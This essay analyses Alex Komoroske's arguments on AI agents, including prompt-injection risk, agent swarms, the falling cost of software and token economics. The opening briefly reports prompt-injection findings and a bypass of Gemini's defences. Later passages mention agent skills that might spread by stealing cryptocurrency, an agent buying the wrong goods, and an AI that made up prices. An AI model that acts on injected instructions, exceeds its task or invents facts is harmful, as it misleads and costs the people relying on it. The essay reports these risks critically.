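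Developers of agents acknowledge the danger. OpenAI warns on its coding agent's settings page, which Willison reproduces, that internet access exposes users to prompt injection, and it leaves that access off by default. The problem is widespread, and in *The Summer of Johann* Willison lists findings that one researcher published in the first half of August 2025, covering ten products from several companies. Defences don't always last. The Hacker News reported in 2026 that Or Yair of the security firm SafeBreach had bypassed protections that Google added to Gemini after the firm's earlier research. Google fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

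So Komoroske is right about the weakness, but these cases are little evidence of how much harm it has done. He told Every that large attacks would come once ordinary people had connected agents to their data. In April 2026, however, he wrote that the practical risk is usually agents "just" being naive, rather than prompt injection. He had already given Shipper an example that involved no attacker, in which a newspaper writer asked an agent to find cheap eggs and got expensive ones delivered.

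Confidential computing wouldn't have protected the egg buyer, because it hides data from the company running the machine but not from the agent. To protect against the agent, Komoroske proposes "contextual flow control," a set of rules about where each piece of data may go. It draws on the scholar Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy means using information in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. In the interview, Komoroske called contextual flow control "still very fuzzy."

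### The case for an integrated assistant

Common Tools sells a product meant to solve the problem Komoroske describes. He calls it "a fabric for your digital life," in which the user and LLM-powered software work on the same private data. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. The September 2025 talk on its website is called "Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future." Komoroske's commercial interest gives him a reason to stress the faults of large companies' assistants, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. The case for those assistants is strong, and much of it comes from his own notes.

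In March 2026 he wrote that trust in a delegate depends on shared interests, competence and relevant context. His argument is nearly all about shared interests. Google does well on the other two, since it employs many of the best AI engineers and already has its users' email, calendars, photos and searches. In April he claimed that no silo can build a good assistant, because silos lack AI expertise and cover only a slice of a person's life. That describes Google poorly, though it may be true of a restaurant-booking site. The reviewer who found Spark creepy also found it "sort of magical." Spark didn't require a new account or any copying of data.

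An integrated assistant also has one company behind it, so the customer knows where to ask for a refund if it wrongly spends $5,000. When the context store, the agent and the model come from three suppliers, each can blame the other two. Komoroske told Every that a single mistake of that size would be "game over" for an agent. That may be too strong, since credit card fraud is common and people keep using their cards because somebody else usually covers the loss.

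In May 2026, Komoroske described two approaches to security. One is to hide in the hills, where few attackers will bother to look for you but your defences are untested. The other is to shelter in a fortress that everybody attacks, and that becomes stronger as a result. He added that the best-defended companies had been able to test themselves with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, while second-tier companies were left exposed. Google could also fix a flaw in Gemini centrally, without waiting for each user to find and repair it.

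Komoroske objects to fortresses because when one is breached, everyone inside is in danger at once. His own design has the same weakness, though with different owners, because many people would rely on a single verified program. It may be harder to guard in one respect, since an operator who can't read users' data is less likely to notice an agent sending it to a thief. His argument about who owns the system is stronger. In June he passed on a point from Mike Masnick, another of the manifesto's drafters, that centralised systems can come under government control as well as pressure for profit. Google's security team can keep thieves out of your email, but it can't protect you from Google's own decisions or from a government that can give Google orders.

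## Emergence and the falling cost of software

Komoroske distrusted central plans long before he worked on AI. His best-known case against them is the slide presentation on coordination headwinds, which compares large companies to slime molds. A slime mold has no brain, but it spreads out in search of food, and the branches that find some thicken while the others wither. In the 2022 Clearer Thinking interview, he described an experiment in which researchers got a slime mold to reproduce Tokyo's railway network. In slides quoted in Roblog's *The Coordination Headwind* (2021), he calls slime molds extremely resilient and good at handling change, and suggests that companies "lean into what they're good at" instead of fighting it.

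### Many small trials

One argument against long plans is that a long chain of likely steps can make an unlikely plan, as Rao points out in his summary of the slides in *Coordination Headwinds*. If a plan has 20 steps and each is 95% likely to work, the whole plan has only a 36% chance of working (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Similar arithmetic supports small bets, since 20 independent trials with a 5% chance each have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. But that success may be worth much less than the finished plan, and the trials aren't independent if they all fail for the same reason.

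Komoroske calls the two approaches building and gardening. A builder makes things match a plan, while a gardener looks for something that can grow by itself, such as a product that gets more useful as more people join, and gives it a little help. In Lenny Distilled's *Thinking like a gardener, slime mold, the adjacent possible* (2024), a digest of quotations from his podcast interview that October, he says that a builder can't create more value than the effort that goes in. That can't be literally true, because a programmer working to a plan can write something that millions of people use. The claim makes more sense if it is about upkeep, since a builder has to keep putting in effort, while a product that spreads by itself needs less as it grows.

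He doesn't recommend gardening everywhere, and told Clearer Thinking that a company facing a familiar problem should go "all in" on a top-down approach. For uncertain goals, he recommended small trials, which have to be cheap as well as safe. His example is a five-dollar doorbell at the back of a building that faces the jungle. Hardly anyone will come that way, but anyone who does must want something badly. In a software company, the doorbell might be a sign-up form at the bottom of a technical document. He also wants a shared long-term goal, because a slime mold without one "explores everything and does nothing." At Google, according to Lenny Distilled, he kept 70% of his team's effort on work everybody already agreed was useful.

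These conditions are sensible, but they make the approach hard to test, even in Komoroske's own success stories. He admits that when the approach succeeds it just looks like luck, and that nobody can rerun a company's history without it.

### Can a swarm beat one agent?

Komoroske applied this thinking to AI in *Swarms of 'agents' can come to better conclusions* (Bits and Bobs, 23 June 2025). He argued that a swarm of agents can reach better conclusions than a single very smart agent, even if they all run on the same model.

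His tentative explanation is about boundaries. Inside a boundary everybody hears everybody else, as in one large room. The more people talk, the noisier it gets, and only ideas close to the average come through. If you divide the room, each group can settle on a different average, so unusual ideas last long enough for somebody to try them, and the good ones can then spread. He thinks the thoughts inside one model resemble each other in the same way. To pass a thought to another agent, a model has to turn it into a particular stream of words, and he thinks this step can produce a different perspective.

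Komoroske gave a more concrete reason in a March 2026 note. He wrote that an LLM's answers are always pulled toward what is already in the conversation, so asking for five different ideas in one conversation works very differently from splitting the job among several. This is plausible, but separate conversations don't change what the model learned in training, so five fresh ones may still produce the same average idea.

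Majority voting helps only if the agents are accurate enough and don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent, but running them costs five times as much. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right just 32% of the time.

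Agents can vote without interacting. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of pooling may suit some supposed multi-agent problems better than a society of agents would. They also found that, of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in LLMs, only a few define a clear way to measure it. Most describe whatever the researchers found most striking, so it is often unclear whether the interaction produced the behaviour or a capable LLM would have done the same alone.

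Swarms can have coordination headwinds too. La Malfa and colleagues cite a survey that attributed 37% of failures in multi-agent LLM systems to agents working at cross purposes or coordinating badly. In one system, two LLMs accidentally swapped roles, repeated instructions and got stuck in endless exchanges. The researchers blame such problems partly on agents talking in ordinary language, which is ambiguous and loses information. Komoroske thinks the benefit comes from putting thoughts into words. Both could be right, because when a message leaves something out, the next agent may avoid a bad idea or miss a fact it needs.

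The paper doesn't compare a swarm with a single agent, so it can't settle Komoroske's claim. A fair test would give both the same model and the same number of tokens, because a swarm that uses ten times as many tokens might do better just by making more attempts. In March 2026 Komoroske wrote that 20 minutes of well-organised swarms equals a day's work by an amazing team. He gave no task, token count or measure of quality, so we can't tell how much of the claimed gain came from the swarm.

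### People as the selectors

Small trials also need a way to select the winners. In *Imagine a system where LLMs generate new combinations* (2025), from the 11 August issue of Bits and Bobs, Komoroske leaves the selection to people. LLMs produce "patterns," small pieces of software that can combine into larger ones. Users keep the useful patterns and ignore the rest, so the LLM doesn't have to identify the good ones. The patterns that users keep then become material for new combinations.

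This design is more plausible than a swarm of identical agents, because people's needs differ. But someone has to try each pattern. If LLMs make 1,000 patterns a week and users have time to try 100, the other 900 go untested, however little they cost to make.

Use is also an imperfect sign of value. In the interview with Every, Komoroske objected to software that responds to what people click on rather than what they intend, yet his selection process relies on what people do. In June 2026 he described crowd-labeling systems as an averaging process that finds the "robustly good" but not the great. If that applies to patterns too, the crowd may bring back the average that he wanted boundaries to prevent.

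Selection can also be dangerous. Komoroske wrote in February 2026 that search engines and social media can let content compete because content can't directly hurt the user's computer. Software can, and a bad pattern might delete someone's files before anybody stops using it. He was especially worried about skills (reusable sets of instructions for agents) that spread by themselves. The ones that copy themselves best would win, perhaps by stealing cryptocurrency to pay for computing.

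By June 2026 Komoroske was also arguing for a human role in the swarm. He wrote that human judgment "will always need to be marbled into agent swarms" because it keeps the output meaningful. He thought the number of agents per person might rise, but the human part would remain. A week earlier he had compared generated variety to 10,000 bowls of oatmeal, all different but not in an interesting way, and said that picking out the interesting ones takes human-style judgment.

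His argument doesn't support the word "always". If a task has a clear test, such as whether a program gives the right output, software can do the selecting. Komoroske himself wrote in the oatmeal issue that even very noisy LLM evaluators help improve agents. People will be harder to replace when the selection depends on what they want.

### The Coasean floor

All these trials depend on software being cheap to make. In Every's *He's Building AI for the Person You Want to Become*, the transcript of his interview with Shipper, Komoroske says that the larger a company gets, the larger a feature must be to be worth its attention. He calls this threshold the Coasean floor, which the transcript garbles as "Ian floor" and "coaching floor." The name refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because doing business through the market has costs. Komoroske credits the phrase to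 "Clay," probably the internet writer Clay Shirky.

Komoroske told Every that at Google he might pitch a feature that would bring in 50,000 daily users, when his colleagues wanted something closer to 50 million. As a hypothetical example, a feature worth $2 a year to each of 50,000 people is worth $100,000 a year. A company that wants its money back within a year won't build it for $300,000, but it might if LLMs cut the cost to $60,000. This is what Komoroske meant when he wrote in June 2026 that the floor had dropped.

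At a large company, though, code is only part of the cost. In 2022 Komoroske talked about having to work with the infrastructure, legal and marketing teams, and LLMs don't remove the need for that coordination. If it accounts for $150,000 of the $300,000, the feature is too expensive even when the code is free. The floor should therefore drop furthest for people who make tools for themselves, since they need nobody's approval and can tolerate flaws. In 2024, according to Lenny Distilled, Komoroske said that LLMs had made "shitty software" much cheaper, and that it was good enough in some contexts.

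Shipper asked whether startups would serve the 50,000 users anyway once LLMs became a commodity. Komoroske pointed to data gravity in reply, so startups may use cheap code to fill niches that need little personal data long before they build a rival to Google Calendar.

### Paying once or paying every time

Software also has to be cheap to run. Komoroske wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code "distills ephemeral tokens into durable value." The model uses up the tokens, but the program it writes remains, and ordinary code costs very little to run. Someone who gives a chatbot the same task every week uses new tokens each time. A month earlier, Komoroske had written that people use LLMs more as interpreters, which work through a program's instructions each time it runs, than as compilers, which translate them once in advance.

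LLMs and ordinary code can work together. In the same February issue, Komoroske suggested looking through last month's requests to an LLM for a simple rule that would have handled 80% of them, and turning that rule into ordinary code. Suppose a company sends an LLM 10,000 requests a month at two cents each. A rule that cost $100 to write would cut the monthly bill from $200 to $40 and pay for itself within a month. He added that the more the requests vary, the less this saves.

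Lasting software raises the question of how much the companies selling tokens can charge. Komoroske turned to the Coase conjecture, which is about a monopolist that sells a durable good. The monopolist wants to charge its keenest customers a high price first and then cut the price for everyone else, but the keenest customers expect the cut and wait. Coase argued that if the company can change its prices quickly and can't convincingly promise to keep them high, it will have to sell at close to cost from the start, even without a competitor.

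Komoroske suggested that this might push the margin on tokens toward zero, then added that it might not, because the Coase conjecture assumes finite demand. His doubt is reasonable because someone who has finished one tool may want another. A bigger problem is that Anthropic sells tokens, which customers use up while making the durable good themselves. This is closer to renting out a machine by the hour, and renting is a standard way for a monopolist to avoid the problem Coase described. Anthropic also has competitors, and ordinary competition can lower its margins whether or not the conjecture applies.

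Prices have also gone up. In June, Komoroske cited Willison's observation that Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved business customers to full per-token prices. He said such matching changes are common when two companies dominate a market.

Even if tokens get cheaper, users may spend more on them. Komoroske predicted this in March, citing Jevons's paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. If the price of a job falls from $1 to 20 cents and a user orders 1,000 jobs instead of 100, the bill rises from $100 to $200. The user may still be better off with ten times as many jobs done, but some of the extra jobs may hardly be worth doing.

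### When sharing saves money

Some generated content costs too much to make separately for each person. In the issue of 8 June 2026, Komoroske gave the example of subtle animations that make software more enchanting. He proposed steering users onto the same paths while letting them feel that they are exploring freely. The system would generate one animation for each path and store it to show to later visitors. He called the resulting cost "logarithmic."

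Whether that is right depends on how many new paths people find as visits increase. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each animation costs 50 cents to generate and that storage is free.

| How visits spread over paths | 10,000 visits | 100,000 visits | 1,000,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching, a new animation every time | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Always the same 200 paths | $100 | $100 | $100 |
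| 200 paths at first, 50 more for each tenfold rise | $100 | $125 | $150 |
| One visit in five needs a new path | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The cost grows logarithmically only in the third row. With a fixed set of paths, it stops growing once somebody has taken each one. In the last row, caching still saves 80%, but the cost grows as fast as the number of visits.

Personal software would tend toward the last row or worse. An animation based on one person's private notes is of little use to anyone else, and sharing it could breach that person's privacy. The saving also comes from giving people less freedom than they think they have, which is an odd aim for an advocate of open-ended software. Komoroske calls the result a "resonant illusion." The illusion seems harmless for decoration, but a user with an unusual need would be worse off if the software quietly led them to the nearest cached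 answer.

### What cheap code leaves behind

The notes themselves contain much of the case against cheap software. Komoroske wrote in June 2026 that "code is a liability." He thinks it always was, and that people overlooked this when code was expensive enough to seem precious. In February he had recommended letting an agent write code just to find out how hard a change would be, then throwing the code away, because any code you keep needs maintenance.

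This weakens the contrast between paying once and paying every time. A person with 100 homemade tools that each break once a year has about two repairs to make a week. An agent may do the repairs, but that takes more tokens, and somebody has to notice when a tool starts giving wrong answers. A lasting tool is still worth paying for if the task is frequent and rarely changes, but the chatbot may be cheaper for something you do twice a year.

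Cheap code can also move work to other people. In the 1 June issue, Komoroske describes senior executives who write poor code with AI and engineers who approve it, then quietly clean it up. He had heard of a group of executives who used AI to update their company's marketing pages during a retreat and published prices that the AI had made up. The story is secondhand, but the incentive is believable, because executives can feel fast while leaving engineers to fix what breaks.

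Komoroske argued in March that people who get more done don't rest more, because each spare minute is now worth more and their competitors are speeding up too. He calls this the "productivity paradox," a phrase economists usually use for the puzzle of new technology that seems to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. His version can't explain that puzzle by itself, because output per hour should still go up if everyone works harder and makes more useful things. It would stay flat only if much of the extra work cancelled out, as when two companies use AI to write twice as many advertisements aimed at the same customers.

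American statistics show little effect of AI so far. The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. These figures come from a simulation of extra spending, most of which goes on imported equipment, and leave out gains in productivity, so they don't measure the value of cheap software. Furman separately says he believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large." *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also finds small effects so far, and reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

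This is only weak evidence against Komoroske. GDP leaves out most of what people make for their own use, so a homemade program that saves its owner an hour every weekend would barely show up. Companies are a better test, because their gains should eventually appear in the statistics. Furman divides them into three groups, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯 2026), a Chinese news article from July. Most companies don't yet use AI on a large scale. Some are less productive for now, because they have hired people to work out how to use it without producing more. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and made large gains. Komoroske's notes on agents come mainly from people who are trying to be in that 10%, so even an accurate account of their experience is weak evidence about the typical company.
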